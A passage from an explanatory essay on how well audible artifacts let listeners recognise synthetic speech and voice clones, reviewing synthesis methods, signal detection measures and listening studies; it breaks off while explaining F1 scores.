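# How long audible artifacts can protect people against synthetic speech and other synthetic media

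## What is an audible artifact, and when does hearing one protect anybody?

Synthetic speech is speech that a computer generates. Computers have produced it for decades, and for much of that time listeners had little trouble recognising it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) lists a robotic timbre, an unnatural melody and breaks between sounds as the usual giveaways. An audible artifact is a fault like these that a person can hear in synthetic speech without instruments.

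In 2019, as Sun and colleagues recount, fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice and got a British energy company to transfer $243,000. In 2024, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice went out to voters during the US primaries. Anyone who heard an artifact in those calls would have had a reason to stop and check, without needing any software. This makes audible artifacts appealing as a defence, but whether they work depends on quite a few things besides the quality of the voice.

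### Kinds of synthetic speech

Text-to-speech software reads written text aloud. Voice conversion software takes one person's speech and renders the same utterance in another person's voice. Either method can produce a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular real person. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, thinks the term "voice cloning" probably goes back to researchers who made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, which can take away the ability to speak. Many current systems need only a few seconds of the target's speech and can imitate a voice that was not in their training data.

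A recording can also be a partial spoof, which is genuine except for a synthetic part, rather than a full spoof, which is synthetic throughout. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Edited Audio*, give the example of changing "I won the election" to "I stole the election" by replacing one word. Older methods paste the new word in and tend to leave a seam. Newer ones generate the word to fit the sound on either side of it.

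Descriptions of flaws in synthetic speech use a few terms from phonetics. The fundamental frequency is the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close, and listeners hear it as pitch. Formants are the resonances of the throat and mouth above the folds. The lowest, called the first formant, depends partly on how wide the mouth is open (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026, *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*). Somebody who sings "ah" and then "ee" on one note keeps the same fundamental frequency but changes the formants. Prosody is the rhythm and intonation of speech. A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and shading to show the energy at each point.

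### Faults, cues and marks

*Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) sorts the faults of synthetic speech by whether they occur in the signal as a whole, in particular speech sounds, or in the prosody. Some are plainly audible. Certain generators make the hiss of "s" and "f" sound metallic, and others smear the small burst in a "p" or "t" until it sounds muffled. Hardly anybody could name other differences by ear, such as those in formant bandwidth. A formant is a resonance of the vocal tract, and its bandwidth is roughly how sharply it is tuned. Soft tissue and friction in a real vocal tract keep the bandwidths of the lower formants at around 40 to 200 hertz, but generators often miss that range.

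A bandwidth of this sort is an acoustic cue, meaning a measurable property of the signal that differs between genuine and synthetic speech, whether or not people hear it. Cues can remain after audible faults are gone. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, compared recordings of three Mandarin speakers with clones of the same three. Fluctuations in loudness at rates of about 5 to 12 per second were stronger in the human speech, even against the better set of clones, yet listeners could barely tell those clones from the people. King goes further and claims that every synthetic waveform contains telltale artifacts, audible or not. If he is right, a laboratory might still find artifacts in a recording that sounds clean, but artifacts that people can't hear don't help someone on the phone.

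Artifacts are accidental, unlike marks that someone adds on purpose. For example, a broadcaster can announce that a voice is synthetic, or hide a watermark in the sound for a matching program to find. Zhang and colleagues note that one can mark synthetic speech when the software generates it, or authentic recordings at the moment of capture. Developers try to remove artifacts, so these become rarer as synthesis improves. Deliberate marks need not fade in this way, but someone has to add them.

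### Three questions about one recording

Suppose a candidate tells a local radio station, "I won the election." Somebody downloads the interview, replaces "won" with "stole" in a clone of her voice, and posts the result from an anonymous account. Every word is human speech, and the candidate's own, except the one that makes the sentence a confession. The file came from an editing program and then an anonymous account, although most of the sound came from the radio station.

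Answering one of these questions correctly doesn't answer the other two, but people easily confuse them. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington and colleagues (2025) played listeners pairs of clips and asked whether both had the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other a clone of that speaker, the median listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs. The figure was only 11% for pairs of different but similar-sounding people, so listeners were recognising the voice and were quite good at judging whose voice it resembled. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, participants were right only about 60% of the time, according to Sun and colleagues' summary of the same work.

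An audible artifact is evidence about whether a human spoke. It doesn't identify whose voice a clone imitates, and it reveals very little about who sent the file. A synthetic voice also need not be deceptive. If a woman with motor neurone disease types a message and plays it in a clone of her own voice, she is the author of the message even though the speech is synthetic. Zhang and colleagues argue that whether an edit counts as fake or harmful depends on disclosure, consent and what the hearer is relying on, and that no detector (software that judges whether a recording is synthetic) can determine these from the waveform. Some editing systems also decode and re-encode the entire recording, so even the words that nobody changed are no longer the original signal. Whether those words should count as synthetic depends on what one wants to know.

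### Hits, false alarms and leanings

To measure how well people spot synthetic speech, we need both the hit rate, the share of synthetic clips that listeners call synthetic, and the false-alarm rate, the share of real clips that they call synthetic. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest listening study so far, found a hit rate of 71.2%. Participants recognised only 64.1% of the real clips as real, so the false-alarm rate was 35.9%.

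The hit rate alone can mislead. Two hypothetical listeners, Ana and Ben, each hear 100 synthetic and 100 genuine clips. Both call 80 of the synthetic clips fake, so both have a hit rate of 80%, but Ana also calls 10 of the genuine clips fake and Ben calls 60 of them fake.

| Listener | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
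| Ben | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

Ben catches as many fakes as Ana mostly because he says "fake" so often. The last two columns separate his hearing from his habits. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology they come from, assumes that every clip leaves the listener with some impression of fakeness, stronger or weaker. The impressions from genuine clips form one bell curve and those from synthetic clips another, and the two overlap. The listener sets a threshold somewhere and says "fake" to everything above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations:

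d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Ana's score is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and Ben's is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. Someone who called 80% of the real recordings and 80% of the fake ones fake would score 0, the same as someone guessing.

Response bias is a general tendency towards one answer. Yang and colleagues compute it as c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. With hits and false alarms defined as here, a negative value means a tendency to answer "fake" and a positive value means a tendency to answer "real". A listener who grows more suspicious lowers the threshold, which raises both hits and false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged. This assumes that the two curves have the same spread, which is more a convenience than a known fact. Müller and Choong's overall rates give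 a d′ of about 0.92 and a c of −0.10, which indicate modest sensitivity and a slight bias towards "fake".

Some researchers, including Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, score a hit when a listener calls a human voice human, rather than when a listener calls a synthetic voice synthetic. This leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. Their listeners reached a d′ of 1.30 with invented AI voices that copied nobody, and 0.10 with clones of real speakers, which was statistically no different from guessing. Both experiments used the same 40 genuine recordings. Listeners called 81% of them human when the invented voices were the alternative and 62% when the clones were. The rate of false alarms, meaning human voices called synthetic, therefore doubled from 19% to 38%, so it depends on the situation as much as on the speech.

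### What has to hold for an artifact to protect

An audible artifact works as a defence only under these conditions:

1. The artifact is present in the recording.
2. It survives the phone line or the compression.
3. The listener notices it.
4. Genuine speech lacks it.
5. The listener acts on it.

To protect someone, an artifact must be present, survive until it reaches the listener, be noticed, and prompt the listener to act. If each condition held in eight out of ten cases where the earlier ones held (an invented figure), the artifact would protect people in about four cases out of ten, since 0.8⁴ is 0.41. The separate condition on genuine speech doesn't affect this figure, but it determines how often people hang up on real callers.

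Whether synthetic speech contains an audible artifact depends partly on the generator. In the older test collection that Sukhdeve and colleagues used, genuine speech had an average first formant of 666 hertz. One voice conversion system came within 7 hertz of that, but the other systems brought the average for synthetic speech down to 553 hertz. A forger can also replace clips that have obvious artifacts. Lavan and colleagues regenerated any clip in which they heard one, reasoning that a real deceiver would do the same. A fraudster can't redo the audio on a live call, so artifacts are probably more common there than in files that somebody had time to polish.

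An artifact may not survive transmission or storage, because codecs, the programs that compress sound for these purposes, discard part of it. Sukhdeve and colleagues trained simple detectors on clean recordings and tested them on speech that had passed through seven channel conditions, from uncompressed sound to ordinary phone lines. They scored the detectors by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. With 36 acoustic measures, the rate varied by 13.1 percentage points between channels. With only four measures, all of the first formant, it varied by 3.4 points, but the rate on clean speech was higher, at 17.0% against 9.5%. These results are for software, and the researchers caution that they show how a formant tracker behaves on degraded sound, which may differ from what happened to the formants themselves. The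 implication for human listeners is still fairly direct, because a traditional phone line takes 8,000 samples per second and so carries nothing above 4,000 hertz, while a good part of the hiss of an "s", including any metallic colouring, lies higher than that.

A listener also has to notice the artifact. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) had 47 people mark the stretches of a recording that sounded artificial, and the score for fully synthetic clips fell below chance. The scoring was harsh, because a listener who flagged one suspicious moment in a fully synthetic clip got credit for that moment and lost marks for the rest. More tellingly, the same people's ratings of how mechanical or expressive a voice sounded did differ between real and synthetic clips, so they picked up on some difference that they did not mark as artificial. The paper also cites earlier work in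 which listeners relied on robotic prosody or odd pauses and breathing, faults that modern systems no longer reliably produce.

It is easy to forget that an audible artifact protects listeners only if genuine speech lacks it. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote four scam-call scripts, including every "uh" and "um", and had both people and a commercial speech generator deliver them. Their 22 listeners relied heavily on pauses and filler words, which were in both versions, and got 37.5% right. The paper reports a d′ near zero. Accuracy that far below half would make it negative, meaning that listeners called human clips synthetic somewhat more often than they did synthetic clips, but 16 clips and two human readers are too few to conclude much from the difference.

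Compression can also add artifacts to genuine speech. Some codecs now use the same neural networks that speech generators use, and according to *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector that has learned to treat their traces as a sign of fakery may flag a genuine message from a voice-messaging app. King expects such codecs may spread to ordinary internet calls, which would make the traces useless as evidence. False alarms also become a bigger problem as fakes become rarer. If Ana, the better of the two invented listeners, hears 10,000 calls of which 100 are clones, she catches 80 clones and wrongly suspects 990 genuine callers, about twelve for every clone she catches.

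Finally, hearing an artifact protects people only if their suspicion changes what they do. Bhatti and colleagues cite research on telephone scams in which people often went along with the caller even while voicing doubts. Those scammers were human, so people doubted the story, not the voice, and a metallic "s" might alarm them more than an implausible tax bill does. If it does not, the share of people who notice an artifact will be larger than the share it protects.

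## What makes synthetic speech sound wrong, and why do the faults disappear?

Most text-to-speech systems work in three stages, and each stage has its own kind of error. A front end converts text into a pronounceable form, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model predicts how the sentence should sound, often as a spectrogram, and a waveform generator turns that prediction into sound. King notes that front-end errors usually affect single words ("Wed 1st" comes out as "wed first"). Acoustic-model errors are subtler and less local, such as a regional accent that shifts within a sentence, while waveform-generator errors affect the whole recording.

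Since the late 1990s, researchers have replaced the acoustic model and the waveform generator several times. Each new design removed an obvious fault of earlier designs, and several introduced new ones.

### Audible joins and constant buzz

The first systems good enough for widespread commercial use joined pieces of real recordings, a method called unit selection. Developers recorded one speaker for tens of hours. For each new sentence, software chose pieces from these recordings that suited the context and fitted together. The first voices of Siri and Alexa came from systems of this type or close descendants. Each piece was human speech, so the voice sounded human, but pitch or timbre could jump where two pieces met. Sun and colleagues add that the prosody sounded mechanical, and that changing the pitch or length of a piece more than slightly created further artifacts. Quality also depended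 on what the speaker had recorded, so a system that said common phrases flawlessly could still say an unusual surname very badly.

The main rival method stored no recordings. A statistical model learned typical acoustic values for each speech sound in its context, and a program called a vocoder built a waveform from those values. Engineers designed these vocoders by hand, using a simplified sound source to imitate the vocal folds and a filter to imitate the throat and mouth. The speech had no joins, but it tended to buzz, and it lacked fine detail because the model had averaged it away.

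Listeners compared the two methods in the Blizzard Challenge, a competition that began in 2005. Teams build voices from the same recordings, and a large panel of listeners judges them. *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech* (King, 2014) reports that joined recordings had won on naturalness every time, even though the joins were audible. Listeners apparently minded an occasional bad join less than the constant buzz of the statistical voices. They found the statistical voices easier to understand, however, and one was as intelligible as human speech.

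Neural networks eventually made both faults avoidable. In 2016 Google introduced WaveNet, a neural network that learned from recordings to generate waveforms far better than a hand-built vocoder could. In the 2017 Blizzard Challenge, systems with vocoders ranked near the top for the first time. One of the two used a vocoder based on WaveNet. By 2020 every entry had a neural acoustic model and a neural vocoder.

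### Skipped and repeated words

The acoustic models of this period brought a different problem. Tacotron 2, which Google published in 2018, is a sequence-to-sequence network, meaning that it converts a sequence of letters into a sequence of spectrogram slices. There are many more slices than letters, so the network matches them using a mechanism called attention, which links each slice to a position in the text. It learns these links from examples, without anyone marking where each sound begins and ends.

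The system skips a word if the link jumps ahead and repeats one if it slips back. The network also has to predict when the sentence is over, and if it misses the end, the speech runs on. FastSpeech 2, a design from 2020, makes such errors much less likely by predicting a duration for every input sound, but the newest systems have mostly stopped using explicit durations.

### From an average to a sample

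Flat intonation came from the acoustic model, so neural vocoders didn't fix it. King explains the flatness with the sentence "I like apples." A speaker might stress any one of the three words, and the text doesn't determine which. A model that learns to give one reading per text will learn something like the average of the three, which no human would give.

An invented example shows why training favoured this. Suppose that each of the three human readings stresses a different word, with the stressed word at a pitch of 200 hertz and the other two at 120. Averaging the readings puts all three words at about 147 hertz. If training penalises the squared error, summed over the words, this flat version has an average penalty of 4,267 against the human readings. Any one of the human readings, used as the model's only answer, would have an average penalty of 8,533, twice as much, because it would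 match one reading exactly but be badly wrong for the other two. Averaging does similar damage to the spectrogram, where it smooths out the peaks and makes speech muffled or buzzy.

The alternative is a generative model, which learns how likely each rendition is and then draws one at random. It would stress "I" in some renditions and "apples" in others, and would hardly ever produce the flat average. This is the main reason recent synthetic speech has lively intonation. However, the rendition is unpredictable, and it can be a bad one because the training data contain bad renditions too. The model will occasionally depart from its text if some transcripts don't match their recordings, or reproduce noise if some recordings are noisy.

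Diffusion and flow models, which developers borrowed from image generation, start with random noise and turn it step by step into a spectrogram or waveform. The other large family is language models over audio codes. A neural audio codec first compresses speech into a sequence of discrete codes. A language model then predicts each new code from the text and the codes so far, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Microsoft's VALL-E works this way. Microsoft trained it on 50,000 hours of speech, and it can imitate a voice from a three-second sample.

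Five seconds of speech can take 250 to 400 such steps, and each result influences the ones after it. If one step in 10,000 went wrong (an invented rate), about 4% of clips with 400 steps would contain an error. King describes errors such as stopping before the end of the text, adding stray speech-like sounds and drifting towards another speaker's voice. Developers commonly run the output through a speech recogniser and discard versions with the wrong words, though he says they rarely report this.

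These models can go badly wrong when words repeat. *Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on sentences such as "The dog was very very very big", with up to 32 repeats, and matched each with a sentence of the same length that had varied words. From six repeats upwards, the models rendered 94.3% of the varied sentences exactly right, but only 18.2% of the repetitive ones. When asked for 128 repeats, four of the models produced a median of 17. F5-TTS, a flow model, had the same weakness. VITS, an older generative model that predicts a duration for every piece of its input, did not, although it was worse than the others on the varied sentences. In effect, an old fault had returned with the return to models that don't predict these durations.

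This may not help a listener much. The gap vanished below six repeats, and few people say "very" six times in a row. A listener who hasn't seen the script also can't tell that the number of repeats is wrong, or that a word was skipped if the remaining sentence makes sense. Buzz was audible to anyone throughout a recording, whereas many of the newer faults are sporadic, and some are noticeable only to someone who knows the script.

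### How a fault becomes a training target

Speech researchers who want to publish a new system usually have to show that it beats an older one, and the standard way to do this is a listening test. Listeners rate short clips from 1 to 5, and the average is called the mean opinion score. Audible artifacts lower this score, so developers have a reason to remove them even if no developer wants to deceive anyone.

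For a long time, researchers found and fixed the faults in synthetic speech by hand. In *Investigating the shortcomings of HMM synthesis*, Merritt and King (2013) tried to separate the effects of each modelling step in the statistical systems of the day, to find which steps were spoiling the speech. King's 2014 review lists many repairs from that period. For example, some teams sharpened the blurred formants, and one replaced the vocoder's artificial source with sampled pulses from real vocal folds.

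Training now removes many of these faults automatically. Developers often train a neural vocoder alongside a second network that learns to distinguish the vocoder's output from real recordings. Training adjusts the vocoder to make the second network fail, so a fault can disappear without anyone hearing or identifying it.

Skipped and repeated words have also become easy to measure. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and the word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the text. If a system skips one word of a ten-word sentence and repeats another, its rate is 20%. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) describes a system that generates several versions of each training sentence and rewards those with low word error rates and a voice close to the target. Its developers also put repeated words, phrases and clauses into the training texts, the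 kind of material the models in the repetition test got wrong.

Rewards of this kind improve only what they measure. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean call-centre voice with a reward based mainly on a speech recogniser's transcripts. The character error rate fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, but the pitch flattened towards a monotone. When listeners compared systems in pairs, the voice's Elo rating fell from 1150 to 754, the lowest in the test. Under the standard Elo formula, listeners would prefer the original about nine times in ten. Adding a reward for resemblance to the target speaker caused many utterances to run on without stopping, and the character error rate rose to 42.63%.

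Shin and colleagues then asked people which of two versions sounded better and trained the model on 200 such choices per round. After the second round the model was rated 1190, the highest in the test. After the first and third rounds it was rated below the 1150 it had before this training, so the gain is less certain than the paper's summary suggests, but all three versions rated far above the monotone one. A year later, *EmphTTS* (2026) addressed the same problem and added an automatic reward for emphasis.

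This seems to me the strongest reason to expect audible artifacts to keep disappearing.

Listeners can rate speech lower for any fault they can hear, and a developer can train a model on their choices without a formula for what is wrong. Making a few hundred comparisons of short clips takes listeners little time.

### Have the scores risen?

One might hope to follow this progress in the yearly results of the Blizzard Challenge. The original scores are no use for that, because the speakers, the languages and the competing systems all change. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, therefore played old entries to new listeners in a single test, with 304 listeners and 187 systems, counting human speech. These are the scores of the best entry from each year they included:

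| Year | Best score in the joint test | Source recordings | Statistically distinguishable from that year's human speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.63 | UK English, one speaker | Yes |
| 2009 | 3.87 | Same speaker as 2008 | Yes |
| 2010 | 4.27 | UK English, professional speaker | No |
| 2011 | 4.12 | US English, professional speaker | Yes |
| 2013 | 4.01 | US English audiobooks | No |
| 2016 | 3.63 | British children's stories | No |

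Listeners' ratings also depend on the speaker and the material, so the lack of improvement in the unadjusted scores over eight years can be misleading. Listeners gave human readings of book sentences 4.09 on average and human readings of news 4.36, so a system built from storybooks started at a disadvantage. When Cooper and Yamagishi adjusted for how each listener had rated each year's material, the gap between the best system and human speech narrowed year by year, apart from an unusually good entry in 2010.

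A system's score also depends on which other systems listeners hear. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, repeated the test with fewer and better systems each time. Listeners tend to use the whole scale even when every system is good, so the weakest of them get low scores. The best entry from 2011 fell 1.28 points, from 4.12 to about 2.84, when listeners heard it with only the ten other top systems. The new listeners were native English speakers and the earlier ones Japanese, which may account for some of the drop. Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022, in separate studies with different set-ups.

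The same effect should make us wary of claims that a system has matched human speech, because including bad systems in a test can hide the differences between good ones. Among the top eleven systems, five of which were human recordings, the large mixed test found only two statistically significant differences between pairs, while the narrow test found 25. King rejects the claim of "human parity" for VALL-E 2, the successor to VALL-E, because it rests on scores from different listening tests.

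The better evidence of progress comes from comparing old and new systems directly. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) compared four neural systems with the best system of each older type from the 2013 challenge. Listeners found the neural systems more natural than the older ones but less natural than a human voice. The older systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013.

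### Where faults may last longer

Listening tests almost always use short, isolated sentences, so they penalize developers very little for an accent or voice that drifts over several minutes. Comparing long recordings would take far more of the listeners' time. Expressive speech is also difficult because linguists have no agreed set of labels for everything a speaker can do with intonation. According to King, models trained on large collections of dialogue can already produce impressive dialogues, but users have little control over how the lines sound.

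Conversation also exposes faults that are rarer in longer sentences. *GEPARD* (2026) describes a model for live dialogue that failed on 60–96% of texts of up to six tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of many ordinary replies, but on only 5% of texts of 13 tokens. A caller whose software failed that often on short replies would fool few people. However, the paper published the remedy along with the fault. Short texts are repeated until they reach about 16 tokens, and the model is trained to prefer good output.

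Accents and small languages lack training data. King points out that VALL-E's published samples failed to reproduce Scottish accents, and Sun and colleagues note that a system may keep an accent steady on common words and lose it on rare ones. The 2025 Blizzard Challenge used Bildts, which has roughly 6,000 speakers in the Dutch province of Friesland (Coler, 2025, *The Blizzard Challenge 2025*). The teams got seven hours of recordings (Hermann, El Hajal and colleagues, 2025, *Idiap kNN-TTS System for the Blizzard Challenge 2025*), while VALL-E had about 7,000 times as much. Speakers of such languages may keep hearing faults for some years after English speakers stop, at least when the caller uses text-to-speech.

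Voice conversion gets around several of these limits because a person supplies the words and the timing. The person behind the clone can count to thirty, answer "yes" and hold a conversation. Many converters copy the length of each sound from the source speaker and only shift the pitch into the target's range. Traces of the source speaker can leak into the output, a characteristic fault of voice conversion, so the quality of the imitation depends on who is speaking.

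## How much has people's ability to spot fakes fallen?

If developers keep removing the faults that listeners can hear, people should be getting worse at spotting synthetic speech. Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, claims that voice cloning has already crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". Some listening tests support this claim, as people did no better than guessing with the clones they heard. People are still right about three times in four with other synthetic speech, and the one large study that repeated an older one found only a moderate decline.

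### The same game in 2021 and 2026

*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) describes an online listening game. Players heard one clip at a time, replayed it as often as they liked, and chose "fake" or "authentic". The game revealed the correct answer after each choice. The clips came from ASVspoof 2019, a dataset that researchers use to test detectors, and 13 generators produced the synthetic ones. Müller and Choong ran the game again in 2025 and 2026 with 138 generators.

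| | 2021 game | 2026 game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Generators | 13 | 138 |
| Hit rate | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Players caught almost the same share of fakes in 2026 as in 2021, but their false alarms (real speech called fake) rose by 8.6 percentage points. On these figures, the players of 2026 were worse at telling real speech from fake. If they had been as sensitive as the players of 2021 and only more suspicious, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes at the new false-alarm rate, but they caught 71%. Müller and Choong conclude instead that people hear artifacts as well as they did in 2021 and have come to distrust real speech.

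Most of the extra false alarms come from the same loss of sensitivity. When synthetic speech sounds more like real speech, the two bell curves overlap more, and a listener whose threshold lies halfway between the peaks makes more mistakes of both kinds. The drop in d′ from 1.21 to 0.92 alone would have raised false alarms from 27.3% to about 32.4%. That accounts for roughly five of the 8.6 points, leaving three or four to be explained by listeners becoming more suspicious.

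### How comparable are the two games?

There are reasons not to take the two hit rates at face value, including how the game chooses its fakes. To avoid wasting rounds on obvious ones, it plays a generator's clips less often the more easily people catch them. In 2021 each generator had a weight of 1 − a/1.03, where a is the share of its clips that players had caught so far. Under this formula, a generator that people catch 95% of the time gets a weight of 0.08, and one that they catch 55% of the time gets 0.47, so players hear the second six times as often.

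This can hide a decline. Suppose, as an invented example, that people in an early game catch half of the generators 95% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. The average over generators is 75%, but the hard half takes up most of the rounds, so the hit rate over all rounds is only 61%. If people in a later game catch every generator 65% of the time, the hit rate rises to 65% even though the fakes have become harder on average. In the actual 2021 game, players caught three generators more than 95% of the time and two others, built on Tacotron 2 and WaveNet, only about 50–60% of the time. The 2026 game also had easy and hard generators, so it is unclear how much the sampling distorts the comparison, or in which direction.

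The real clips changed too. In 2021 the real and synthetic clips came from one collection. In 2026 the real ones came from three: LJSpeech, in which one woman reads from non-fiction books; In-The-Wild, which consists of clips of public figures from the internet; and ASVspoof 5, a successor to the 2019 collection. Most of the fakes came from a fourth, MLAAD. The file names in the data released on Hugging Face show that many of these fakes are readings of old novels such as *Jane Eyre* and *The Emerald City of Oz*. A player who is shown the right answer after every round could learn that readings of old novels are usually fake, without hearing an artifact. That would make the 2026 sensitivity look better than it was.

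LJSpeech may have had the opposite effect. Several of the generators in the game were trained on LJSpeech, so they imitate the woman who reads in the real clips. A player who has just learned that one of these imitations was fake could easily mistake a real clip of her for another fake.

Players in the 2021 study also had more practice. They averaged 32 rounds, compared with 20 in 2026, and had to play at least ten to be counted, whereas Müller and Choong counted anyone who had played five. Since players improve over roughly their first 20 rounds, this slightly raises the 2021 group's scores relative to the 2026 group's. A fall of 0.3 in d′ is a fair but rough estimate from the published rates, and the true change between comparable sets of clips could be much larger or smaller.

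Synthetic speech seems to have changed more than its listeners have. Lancaster University's *Speech editions* gives results from a public quiz that still uses ASVspoof 2019. Players hear 15 clips of three to five seconds and learn their score only at the end. By July 2026 the quiz had 1,681 scored responses, with an average of 69.8% correct. In the 2021 game, people got about 67% right in their first ten rounds. The two selections of clips differ, and people choose whether to take part, so a gap of three points means little. Still, the quiz score would probably be lower if people had become much worse at hearing the old faults. The quiz page doesn't give separate rates for human and synthetic clips, so the results can't show whether people have become more suspicious.

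In the first game, native English speakers did slightly better than others, and accuracy fell with age. By 2026, in the second game, neither native language nor age made a clear difference. People who rated themselves as computing experts scored only about four points higher than everyone else.

### Which generators do people miss?

The differences between generators in the 2026 game are easier to interpret than the change since 2021, because all the generators shared one set of real clips and one crowd of players. These are five of the ten groups that Müller and Choong distinguish, with d′ worked out from the common false-alarm rate of 35.9%:

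| Type of generator | Hit rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services, such as ElevenLabs | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Language models over audio codes, such as VALL-E | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Sequence-to-sequence models, such as Tacotron 2 | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| Flow models, such as F5-TTS | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| Generators from the ASVspoof 5 collection | 85.9% | 1.44 |

Although the overall hit rate is stable, people caught about three in four fakes from sequence-to-sequence models but only 65.4% of those from commercial services and language models combined. Müller and Choong point out that commercial services and language models are also among the easiest systems to obtain, and so perhaps the most likely to be misused.

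Commercial clips can have made up only about a tenth of the two groups' 8,929 judgments, because the combined figure is so close to the one for language models. The figure for commercial services, the most alarming in the table, therefore rests on roughly a thousand answers. That is enough to place it clearly below the figure for sequence-to-sequence models, but too few to judge any single company with much confidence.

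Müller lists two employers, the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices. (Choong lists only the institute.) The game included Resemble's commercial voices and its open model, Chatterbox, and a finding that commercial voices are the hardest to catch is good publicity for a company that sells them. The researchers have released every judgment with the name of the generator, so outsiders can check the result, and other groups have found commercial clones at least as hard to spot.

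Newer designs are not always harder to catch. People spotted flow models slightly more often than Tacotron 2, which came out years earlier. Some older systems were also already very good. The two hardest generators in the first game had hit rates of 50–60%, which at the 2021 false-alarm rate means a d′ between 0.6 and 0.9. That made them about as difficult as the average commercial voice in the second game. Comparing the hardest two of 13 generators with a group average makes the older systems look better than they should, but even in 2021 not everyone could hear the fakes.

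### Clones from a commercial service

Studies focusing on voice clones tend to find lower sensitivity. Lavan and colleagues found the lowest d′, 0.10. Their 50 listeners called 58% of the clones human, almost as many as the real recordings. The clones came from ElevenLabs, whose software needed only about four minutes of each person's speech. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed the clones with invented voices, which people find easier to spot, and 50 new listeners called 72% of the real voices and 70% of the clones human. The average d′ was 0.13, which is statistically different from zero but too small to be of much help to anyone. Listeners rated some clones as more real than the people they imitated, and others as much less real.

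*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reports better detection of clones from the same ElevenLabs service. Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 speakers and asked 300 people to judge single clips, half of them real. Participants correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a d′ of 0.73, seven times Lavan's.

The recordings may explain a good part of the difference. Lavan and colleagues used one read sentence per voice and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, real or synthetic, so that listeners could not rely on obvious blemishes. Barrington and colleagues kept these sounds and included spontaneous answers to questions. Every listener in their study correctly classified the same six clips. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and many "um"s and "ah"s.

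So the listeners in the second study may have succeeded partly by noticing sounds such as an "um" or traffic noise in the human recordings, rather than faults in the clones. These sounds offer weaker protection than audible artifacts, because many genuine recordings are clean and scripted, and a forger can add the sounds to a fake. Barrington and colleagues advise people to ignore background noise, because it did not affect performance across all the clips.

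Listeners seemed to judge clips more accurately when they were longer or more spontaneous. In a small follow-up with 25 new clips and 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips, 76.7% for unscripted ones, and 83.3% for clips in which somebody read out a question and then answered it. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not fully separate the two effects. On this evidence, Lyu's threshold fits a short, clean, scripted message fairly well, but fits half a minute of unscripted speech less well.

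Hany Farid, one of the three researchers, has a commercial interest in the subject. According to the statement in the preprint, he co-founded a company that develops methods to detect AI-generated content and sits on the steering committee of a coalition for signed provenance. Both could benefit from a finding that people cannot rely on their ears. But his group measured a sensitivity well above Lavan's, so there is no sign that the interest made the result more pessimistic.

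### What an F1 score of 0.48 means

*Tracking the trend in how speech synthesizers deceive people* (Šalko and colleagues, 2026) compares an older and a newer generator using the same speakers, and *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) gives the main results. Eighty-two ordinary listeners judged sentences spoken by nine English-speaking public figures and by clones of them. The clones were made with YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, and with the ElevenLabs service from 2024, each using about three minutes of each person's speech. For full spoofs, the listeners' F1 score was 0.92 with YourTTS and 0.48 with ElevenLabs. For partial spoofs, in which one sentence out of four was synthetic, it fell from 0.90 to 0.29.

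F1 combines two proportions. Recall (R) is another name for the hit rate. Precision (P) is the share of the clips called synthetic that really are synthetic. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that is low whenever either of them is low:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

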